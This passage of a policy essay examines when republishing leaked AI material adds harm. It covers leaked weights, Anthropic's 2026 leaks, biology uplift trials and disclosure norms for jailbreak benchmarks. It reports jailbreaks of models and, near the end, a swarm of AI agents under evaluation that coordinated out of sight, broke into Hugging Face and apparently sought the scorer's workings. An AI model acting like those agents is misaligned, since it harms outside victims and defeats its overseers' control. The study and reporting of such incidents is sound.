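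Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The first limit means the framework alone can't settle whether to release a model. The second is more serious for weights than for a document, because people can keep finding new uses for a model years after it leaks, whereas a document's contents stay the same.

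### How OpenAI judged its own open model

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It assumed that people would try to make the models more dangerous, so its researchers tried first. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and hacking. They let it search the web for the biology questions and gave it a programming environment for the hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

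OpenAI concluded that this worst version did not reach the level it calls "High" in either area, and that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but on most of the tests at least one of them came close.

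OpenAI deliberately made the comparison unfavourable to gpt-oss by testing a specially trained version of it against the other models as their developers had released them. Similar training might have improved the others too, which would have narrowed the gap. It is sensible to err in this direction before doing something irreversible.

The same method would suit leaked weights. A tester should take the leaked model, make it as dangerous as a capable criminal could, and compare it with the best open-weight model on the tasks that matter. Testing the leaked model unmodified would miss what modified versions could do. Comparing it with a closed model would be misleading, because the owner of a closed model can block users or add filters.

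Somebody with a leaked file, though, rarely has OpenAI's staff or computers, and training a model to be good at biological weapons is risky for an amateur. The test is better suited to the developer or a government laboratory, which could advise hosts privately on how much a leak matters. OpenAI was also judging its own product, with tests that measure knowledge and problem-solving more than the ability to carry out an attack. And it accepted a small increase in biological capability, which is harmless once but adds up if every developer does the same.

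### How long a leaked model stays ahead

The best open model keeps improving, so a leaked model's advantage shrinks. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on two models. In 2024, NTIA had recommended that the US government track this lag.

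The lag gives an estimate of how long leaked weights would be more capable than any model people can download legally. If the lag is four months, weights leaked a month after the model's release would keep that lead for about three months, and weights stolen three months before release would keep it for about seven.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals would cause ten incidents a month using the leaked model but only six using the best open one. If the model leaked three months before open models caught up, the leak would add twelve incidents. If open models lagged by seven months instead of four, they would catch up six months after the leak, which would then add twenty-four. Someone who rehosts the model halfway through that period can add only to the harm in the remaining months, and someone who rehosts it two years later adds almost nothing. The closing gap is a better reason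 for calm about rehosting than the number of copies already in circulation, because it applies even to people who don't have a copy.

The estimate can be wrong in several ways. The lag is an average over many tasks, and the gap may be wider on the task that matters. The higher of the two cyber figures is already nearly twice Epoch's general one, and two models are a small sample. An open model can also match a closed one on tests but be worse at a long and messy job such as breaking into a company's network.

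The lag is also based on past releases, and it could grow if companies stop giving away their best models or governments restrict them. Someone who hosts a leaked model because they expect an equally capable one to be free soon may therefore be wrong.

A leak can itself shorten the leaked model's lead, because other developers can study the weights or train their own models on the leaked model's answers, a technique known as *distillation*. The lead would then end sooner partly because the leak had made other models more capable. Counting only the months of lead would miss this harm and make the leak look less harmful the more it helped other developers.

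The harm is also likely to be uneven over time. Attackers may do most of their damage in the first few weeks, before defenders have fixed the flaws that the new model can find. A four-month delay is therefore more valuable than its length suggests if defenders have early access to the model and use it to fix those flaws.

### What hosts have to do

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives US websites that host other people's files a strong incentive to respond to copyright complaints. It generally protects a host from paying damages for its users' infringement if the host promptly removes material when the owner complains. The host does not have to search for infringing files on its own. Meta used this law against a tool for downloading LLaMA. Under European law, a host can similarly lose its protection if it knows that material is illegal and does not act promptly.

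It is unclear whether copyright covers weights, because the numbers come from a training process rather than a human author. Many hosts will still remove the files after a complaint to avoid a lawsuit. But a copyright complaint doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous. A company can file one to remove a harmless old model, and it might stay silent about a dangerous leak to avoid confirming that the files are genuine. If the company says nothing, as Mistral more or less did, the host gets no formal notice.

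So a host needs its own rule for dangerous models. In discussing fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues say they think stopping the spread of the image models themselves is generally not feasible, because the models run on ordinary devices, but that cracking down on versions tailored to producing such images is both feasible and justified. A host could likewise remove a version of a leaked language model that someone has trained for hacking, even if the original is widely available, because the tailored version saves criminals work that the original does not.

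Hosts can do more about large leaked models than small ones. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more effective. Companies that run models for customers also know which models they are running, so a developer could warn them about a leak. Neither measure affects a 7-billion-parameter model running on a laptop. But a leaked frontier model would probably be much too large for a laptop, so a few weeks of cooperation between hosts could keep most people from using it, at least until someone produced a good compressed version.

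Removing the files from one site does not help much if another site posts them an hour later. Kapoor and colleagues mention coordination as a problem their framework can reveal but not solve. Hosts could share digital fingerprints of leaked files so that each can recognise exact copies. Compression changes the fingerprint, so they would also have to look for altered versions.

### Whether leaked weights count as published

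No general law makes leaked weights free for everyone to use. Someone who steals them may still have broken laws against hacking or theft of trade secrets. The legal position of people who receive them later is less clear.

An older case about DVDs suggests how courts might reason. In 1999 a program that could unlock encrypted DVDs spread quickly online, and the industry sued people who had posted it, claiming it contained a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court ruled for one of them, Andrew Bunner, because there was no good evidence that the information was still secret when he posted it. A person who rehosts widely copied weights could make a similar argument. However, the case concerned the industry's property, and the court did not decide whether Bunner's copy did further harm.

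In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The rule exempted weights that were already published, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The second exemption was a rough test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already public.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export regulations do not cover software that has already been widely distributed. The essay also says that giving a foreigner access to model weights is probably a "release" of technology, which can count as an export. Together, these points would make the legal status of a leak depend on whether leaking something counts as publishing it. The regulation refers to material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A leaked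 file may be available to everyone in practice while its owner's licence still forbids sharing, so lawyers could argue either way.

It would be odd if a leak automatically lifted an export control, because a thief could then lift the control by uploading the file. But a rule that ignored the leak entirely would punish people for exporting files that were already available abroad. The sensible rule is the one the British government suggested for official secrets, under which a second disclosure is not an offence if it is unlikely to do further harm.

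For now the question is mostly theoretical. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The formal repeal, which removed the specific control on model weights, took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The government can still act against a particular company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials acted after hearing that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it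 ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented, because the department had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn it. Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because Anthropic still controlled the weights. The company turned two models off around the world and could later turn them back on. No order could have done that if the weights had leaked onto a thousand computers.

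Controls on hardware might still have some effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer publishes weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power looks like one. The rule that repealed the control on weights also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. Such a rule could make a huge leaked model harder to use on a large scale, but it would not stop anyone from running a small one.

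Any future law against rehosting weights would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are. The *Progressive* case offers little guidance because no higher court ruled on it.

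### An alleged leak in November 2026

In November 2026 people online claimed that an Anthropic checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, had leaked. The claim is disputed and unverified. Anthropic's accidental release of the Claude Code source earlier that year included no weights, so it does not make the claim more likely.

Such a claim is hard to check, because the parameter count on a hosting page proves little. A joke upload called *leviathan-19t* appears on Hugging Face as a model with 19 trillion parameters but contains nothing. According to its description, the site counts parameters from the labels at the start of each file without checking the data.

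A model that writes like Claude, or says it is Claude, is weak evidence that the leaked files are Claude's weights, because anyone can train a model on Claude's answers. Stronger evidence would be the files giving the same answers as Anthropic's own service on many unusual prompts, with the same probabilities for each word. Anthropic could find out for certain by comparing the files with its own, but publicly confirming a match would tell everyone that the files were worth downloading.

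People sometimes host a suspicious file so that others can test it. If the file is fake, this wastes people's time and may spread malicious software. If it is real, the testers have helped distribute a powerful model before anyone knows what it can do. A host who wants to know whether the file is real could instead send it privately to Anthropic or a government laboratory and keep it offline until they reply. The public loses very little by waiting, since a week's delay doesn't change whether the model is real.

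## Anthropic's leaks of 2026

Anthropic had three security lapses within a few weeks in the spring of 2026, and none was reported to have exposed model weights. In March the company left unpublished files where strangers could read them. Five days after closing that gap, it accidentally shipped Claude Code's source code. In April some outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at breaking into software. People had different material to republish each time, and different people stood to be harmed.

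### The draft post about Mythos

Anthropic kept the images, documents and draft pages for its website in a central store that anyone could query without logging in. The software made each new file public unless somebody changed a setting, and the company had apparently forgotten to change it for some files. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages were available to anyone who knew how to request them.

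Fortune, the magazine Nolan writes for, asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the material. Fortune told Anthropic about the open store on Thursday 26 March, Anthropic closed it, and Fortune published two articles late that evening. Waiting for Anthropic to close the store protected more information than cutting details from the articles could have. While the store was open, any article about it would have led readers to search its thousands of files. Once it was closed, they could learn the contents only from Fortune or from someone who had kept a copy.

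The delay did Fortune very little harm, and Anthropic probably needed it urgently. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had also found the documents. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can now search for such files and spot patterns in their names, so material that only experts used to find is becoming easier for everyone else to find.

The second article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), quoted short passages from a draft blog post. The draft named the model, described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities," and set out a plan to let defenders use it first. Fortune also described an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside, and mentioned a file whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. It did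 not name the hotel or the employee, or print the store's address. Readers lost nothing from these omissions, and Fortune could have left out the manor as well.

Fortune's warning came too late to keep the drafts private. Mugglehead, a small news site, says that online observers had archived parts of the material before Anthropic closed the store. On 27 March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the full drafts had allegedly surfaced online. The two versions of the post differed only in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara. The drafts matched what Fortune had published, and added the reason for the name and a few more details about the model's high cost and gradual release.

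So the full text did hardly any further harm. The draft said Mythos was dangerous, but judging by the two outlets' descriptions, it contained no attack method that an editor would have needed to remove. The extra details mainly interested rivals and customers wondering about the price.

Fortune's articles added more than the full drafts did, because they drew attention to the model and got Anthropic to confirm that it existed. Without that confirmation, a draft in a web store might have been discarded marketing copy. Anthropic had little reason to stay silent, because it planned to announce the model anyway. About two weeks later, it released Mythos to a limited group so that defenders could harden their systems, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*.

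Hackers who read about Mythos in March still couldn't use it. Defenders who read the same articles got about two weeks' extra notice of what was coming, and the public learned that Anthropic thought its own product posed unprecedented risks. It isn't clear that anybody did much with those two weeks, but on balance the articles probably did some good.

### The source code of Claude Code

On 31 March a routine update to Claude Code included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the program's complete source code, about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the code across GitHub and begun to analyze it.

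Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice that evening. According to Ars Technica, the notice focused on one repository (an online folder of code) and nearly 100 named forks, which are copies made by other users. GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

Many of the repositories affected by the takedown were forks of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. One developer's fork contained no leaked code, only a small edit of his own, and PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz calling the takedown an abuse of copyright law. The forum user who had opened a thread about the leak also received a notice that seemed to be mistaken. Anthropic then said that the takedown had affected more repositories than intended and scaled it back significantly, according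 to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

GitHub said in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would require copyright owners to investigate and report each fork, because forks can differ a lot from the original. In 2026 it instead accepted a general allegation about thousands of forks.

The mistaken takedowns also make the leak look more widespread than it was. *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Schechner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had forced the removal of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the code, but some of those repositories had never held any leaked code. There were many real copies, but someone deciding whether to host another should not treat the number of takedowns as a count of them.

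Takedowns were even less effective against rewritten versions. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* describes a South Korean developer who used an AI tool to rebuild the core of the program in another programming language and published the result before sunrise. Copyright protects how code is written much more than the ideas in it, so the legal status of a rewrite is uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* notes that rewriting kept the code available despite the takedowns.

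A good translation of a program is as useful as the original to someone who wants to learn how it works. If leaked code were dangerous, publishing a translation would be as dangerous as republishing the original, and an AI tool can now produce a translation overnight.

### What rivals and attackers could learn

Claude Code consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and limits what it does. The harness leaked, and rivals probably gained the most from it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (the title seems to count repositories as notices) says that outsiders had already worked out parts of the code, but that the leak first made clear how the program assembles the context it gives the model. An early version of Claude Code had also leaked in February 2025.

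The unreleased features were newer. Axios lists an assistant that keeps working while its user is idle, and a way for Claude to review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones. These features showed rivals what Anthropic was planning, but they were not a very reliable guide. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said most of the company's experiments are never released.

Large competitors could presumably have worked out much of the harness themselves. Live in the Future argues that start-ups and smaller laboratories gained more, because they lacked the resources to build something comparable. This places the smaller companies in the Goldilocks zone.

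Attackers could learn from the leaked code how the program handles files on a user's computer and enforces its limits. The security company Tanium warned that this gave them "useful insight into internals, workflows and likely abuse paths" (Business Standard). Paz was more concerned about what the code revealed of Anthropic's internal systems, which he thought could help sophisticated attackers get around safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

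People who obtained the leaked code did not get the Claude model, because it runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic said that the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. An attacker who found a weakness in the program could use it against people who run Claude Code, but Anthropic can fix the program and send out an update. The danger to users was therefore limited, and it should shrink as the program changes.

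Security researchers could look for the same weaknesses and report them. Customers learned a few things they might want to know, such as that the program notes when users swear at it, which Cherny said was one way of telling whether people were having a good experience. According to Live in the Future, the code also included an instruction for Claude not to reveal internal Anthropic information when contributing to public software projects. Journalists could report such findings in a sentence or two, so the public could benefit from them without another copy of the code.

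The forum user had assumed that the news was everywhere and that discussing it would do no more damage. This was true of that thread, because anyone who wanted the code could find it, Anthropic had confirmed that it was genuine, and discussing what the leak meant didn't give anyone the files.

The same argument would have failed a week earlier, before Anthropic closed its website store. The Mythos drafts were also public then, in the sense that anyone could fetch them, but a thread pointing to the store could have exposed everything else in it. The argument would also have been weaker if the Claude Code thread had become a guide to bypassing the program's safeguards, since most people with a copy of the code would not have known how to do that.

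### Commercial injury and danger to others

Much of the alarm about the Claude Code leak concerned money. By February 2026 the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and Anthropic hoped to go public. According to the subheading of Schechner's article, the takedown was meant to keep competitors from cloning the tool's features. Paul Price, who founded a security company, told Business Insider that the leak was "more embarrassing than detrimental."

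*Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an entry in an OECD incident database, lists economic and reputational harm to business, along with a possible threat to national security that has not yet caused harm. The entry is machine-written and mixes the leak with unrelated disputes, so it is weak evidence.

One way to tell commercial injury from danger to others is to ask whether the harm would remain if the owner had published the material on purpose. If Anthropic had chosen to release Claude Code's source, it could hardly complain of an injury, even though rivals would have learned just as much. But the program's users would be no safer, because attackers would also have learned just as much, so that harm counts as danger to others.

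By this test, most of the harm from the Claude Code leak was commercial. Commercial harm still matters, because companies will invest less in software if rivals can take it, which is a good reason to have copyright law. But a rival's customers can benefit from a better product, whereas only the attacker gains from learning how to break into someone's computer.

Helping rivals could also endanger the public if it let careless companies build more capable agents sooner. This worry is reasonable in general but seems weak here, because a rival still needs a strong model to put in the harness, and outsiders already knew a fair amount about how the harness worked.

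Takedown notices are designed to protect copyright, not to assess whether material is dangerous. In April 2026, takedowns removed thousands of repositories, including harmless ones, while rewritten versions of the leaked material stayed up. If that material had been dangerous, the takedowns would have done almost nothing to contain it.

The takedown may have protected Anthropic's business better than the surviving copies suggest. A company with lawyers has good reason not to build its product from code that it knows a competitor leaked by accident, even if the code is easy to find, and the takedown is a reminder of the legal risk. But copyright won't deter a criminal who wants to find a weakness in Claude Code.

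### Outsiders with access to Mythos

In April, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online chat group had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises how they got in. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access to its systems. The group combined this access with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training services to AI developers, and guessed where to find the model.

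The article describes unauthorised use of Mythos, although its title says that the group leaked the model. The group's members could put questions to Mythos on somebody else's computers, much as a customer would. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but there was no sign they had got beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating.

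The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks and asked Mythos only for harmless things such as simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group did this to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention, which is less reassuring than a lack of interest in hacking would be.

David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, was not surprised. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, and he thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. At the invented leak rate from the bird flu example, 0.1% per person per year, 3,000 people would have a 5% chance of keeping a secret for a year. Lindner also said that China must already have breached Mythos, but the chat group's success is not much evidence of that.

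Reporters explained the method in enough detail to show what had gone wrong. This probably helped few imitators, because a reader without a contractor's access could not have repeated it. Other companies could learn from the story to check what their suppliers can access. Those companies did not need more precise details, which might have been risky to publish because the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

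The Mercor breach's role is more worrying for anyone who republishes leaks. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about people Mercor had recruited. Someone who hosted a copy could have recognised the serious threat to those people's privacy without noticing that the data also contained information about how Anthropic organised its systems. That information was useless to almost everyone, but it became dangerous when someone with the right access read it.

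Nobody can search a large leak for every detail that might one day complete somebody's plan, but a host can expect a large, unsorted collection to contain some. Hosting all of it is therefore harder to defend than quoting the few documents that matter to the public. Paz had a similar worry about the Claude Code source, although the reports on the Mythos access do not link that access to the Claude Code leak.

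### What leaked weights would have added

Anthropic kept a different amount of control after each of the three incidents, but always more than it would have kept if the weights of Mythos had leaked.

| What outsiders obtained | What they could do with it | What Anthropic could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft posts and other website files | Read about its plans and an unreleased model | Close the store and change the plans |
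| Source code of Claude Code | Copy the tool and look for weaknesses in it | Fix the tool and keep control of the model |
| Access to Mythos | Use the model while the access lasted | Look for misuse and cut the users off |
| Weights of Mythos (hypothetical) | Run, copy and modify the model on their own hardware | Very little |

Being able to cut users off is useful. Nolan recounts that Anthropic discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into roughly 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. If the group had been running stolen weights on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably no way of knowing which organisations to warn.

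Monitoring did not keep the chat group out of Mythos. But according to Tom's Hardware, the members asked only for simple websites to avoid being noticed. If that is right, monitoring still limited what they did with the model. People with the weights would not have had to hold back. The test of imagining that the owner had agreed has a clear result here too, because the weights would be about as dangerous if Anthropic had released them itself.

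## Details of dangerous AI capabilities said to be online already

People who test AI models for danger often end up with dangerous material, such as instructions a model gave for making a weapon or a prompt that gets past its safeguards. When they write up their results, they have to decide how much of this material to publish. A common argument for publishing it is that readers could already find the same thing online.

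Developers use a similar argument when they release models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes tests of versions with much of their tendency to refuse requests removed. The testers considered an attacker working at home, so they excluded biological and nuclear weapons as too hard to make there. They judged that none of the weapon recipes the models produced was complete enough to follow at home, and that none went beyond what was already on the web.

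The gaps in the recipes are a better reason for calm than the presence of the same facts online. Comparing the recipes with the web shows only that the facts are available somewhere. An attacker would still have to find the right pages, reject the wrong ones and put the information in order, and a model may do much of that in a single answer.

### Comparing people instead of texts

An *uplift trial* makes a better comparison, between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. Uplift is the increase in someone's ability to do a harmful task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one the internet and the other the internet plus an AI model, and set both the same tasks. The internet-only group's results show what people can do with what is "on the internet anyway."

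*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless substitute materials for tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the tasks or told them which supplies to use. One group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

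The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

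The pooled estimate for the three core tasks was 1.32 times the success rate with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of a thousand novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies about 21 more successes, and the ends of the interval imply about 20 fewer and 89 more. Success here means completing a harmless exercise in a fully equipped laboratory, which falls far short of making a weapon.

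"Only the internet" is becoming harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that AI writes some of the pages they find. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search results, although four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to study. The trial therefore compared AI with a version of the internet that most people no longer use. In 2026, someone who says that information is "on the internet anyway" may mean that a search engine's AI will explain it.

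### What the null result shows

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Safeguards can't easily explain the gap between forecast and result, since the classifiers were turned off.

The trial is poor evidence that the models gave no help at all, because so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and if AI had tripled them, about 73%. The pooled estimate is more informative, because it makes a very large effect unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a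 fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The uplift found in 2025 was well below fivefold.

The models have also changed. A member of the team, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), called the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and noted that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR's post suggests running such a trial about twice a year and adjusting safeguards afterwards, but says this works only for releases that a developer can reverse, which does not include printing a dangerous answer.

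How much a model adds to the internet also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison using written questions and computer work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The groups were small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the computer tasks, but the effect was too large to attribute to chance. So the claim that a model adds nothing to the internet was false for these tasks, though it may have been roughly true for laboratory work.

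Both trials studied novices. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own model. Its assessment doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, who tested older models on people with neither skill nor resources. Well-resourced actors already have laboratories and trained staff, so what they lack is more likely to be knowledge. If Anthropic is right, a printed answer may most help the people who defenders of publication tend to assume already know everything.

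In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes that evaluators state in advance which attackers they are worried about, describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would prevent the common mistake of concluding from a result about untrained students that nobody gains anything.

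### Newer evidence and a moving baseline

No comparable laboratory result exists yet for novices using the models of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 2025 trial for its laboratory evidence on novices.

Developers also compare models directly. In November the company Reflection published *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares its new open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models on automated biology tests. Such tests can show whether Beam contains more biology knowledge than the other models, but not how much any of them would help someone who already has internet access.

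Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited," meaning no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, but the next four were within a percentage point. All 13 scored well above 31%, the test makers' reference score for human experts. The close scores support the claim that Beam adds little danger beyond that of its rivals. They also suggest that "online already" has come to mean available from another model. Information may be available in that sense even if no web page explains it as well.

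### A printed answer differs from access to a model

None of these trials tested the effect of printing a particular answer. A printed answer offers less than a model does, because readers can't ask it follow-up questions. But it may help a novice more than the model would.

Novices are often bad at getting good answers out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of models. An answer in a research paper is likely to come from somebody who knows how to ask, so printing it saves readers from having to learn that skill.

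Novices also can't tell which answers are right. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong," according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An evaluator who publishes an answer and marks it as correct solves that problem for them. The mark may add more danger than the text does, because the same answer may have been on a forum for months among a dozen wrong ones.

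### The MLCommons disclosure test

MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has set out a way to decide what to publish. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%.

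Before releasing a finding, they ask whether it merely documents a weakness or "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. They treat every publication as irreversible and consider the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They also ask whether attackers are short of information or of materials. Alberts should have asked that about the milk paper.

| Subject | What MLCommons published | What it kept for authorised reviewers |
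|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how well each worked | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Models | Each model's overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Each model's results by type of harm and by type of attack |
| Scoring | The scoring rules and measured error rates | The models that acted as judges, their instructions and thresholds |

MLCommons took the attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It could have argued that all of them were already available, but it still withheld the list. An attacker would otherwise have to search a large literature, much of it out of date. A short list of attacks that worked in a recent test would shorten that search considerably, which makes publishing it another example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

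The list would help amateurs more than experts. An expert could download the same open-weight models, try the published attacks and make a similar list, perhaps in a few days, so withholding it gives little protection against capable attackers. Withholding it also helps keep the test valid. If the exact prompts were public, a developer could train a model to refuse those prompts and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when a few of their volunteers found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one of the benchmarks early.

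MLCommons withheld some results more because of concerns about accuracy than because of danger. Child-safety experts told it that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results later, but its automated judges still make too many mistakes to produce a reliable figure for each model. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish more than results pooled across models.

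The test's weakness is the word "materially." A detail that saves a professional an hour may save a beginner a year, so an evaluator who doesn't specify the type of attacker can reach either answer. James Zhang's list of attributes would help here.

### Full detail or a summary

One argument for publishing full detail is that other researchers can't repeat an experiment without the prompts. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, a rival benchmark, requires openness from anyone who submits an attack. Readers who see only a summary must also trust the evaluator, who may be the model's developer or a company that sells protection against jailbreaks. Secrecy about botulinum toxin H made a mistake harder to catch for the same reason.

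The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, and said the model then produced instructions for several kinds of weapon. CBS News' 2026 story *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* named the kinds of material but printed none of the instructions. Readers could understand the problem without them, but they could not tell whether the instructions would have worked, and CBS mentions no independent expert who checked. The summary supports the claim that the model would try to help, but gives much less evidence of how dangerous its help was.

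CBS also explained in a sentence or two how Mindgard had jailbroken the model. This probably did little harm, because thousands of open-weight models modified to stop refusing are already available to download, and a determined person doesn't need a clever prompt. This argument works well for a jailbreak of an open-weight model. It is weaker for a closed model, which has no uncensored copy to download, although the developer can at least block a prompt after learning of it. The argument also doesn't justify printing the answers that the jailbreak produced.

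Defenders sometimes need the details urgently. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, CBS reports. A rule that withholds dangerous details from everyone also withholds them from victims, unless someone has arranged their access beforehand.

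### The reports on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and METR published accounts of the attack in August. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examines how the agents worked together. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

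METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. MLCommons keeps details of its scoring private partly so that developers can't tune their models to it. The attack suggests that models may also look for such details themselves.

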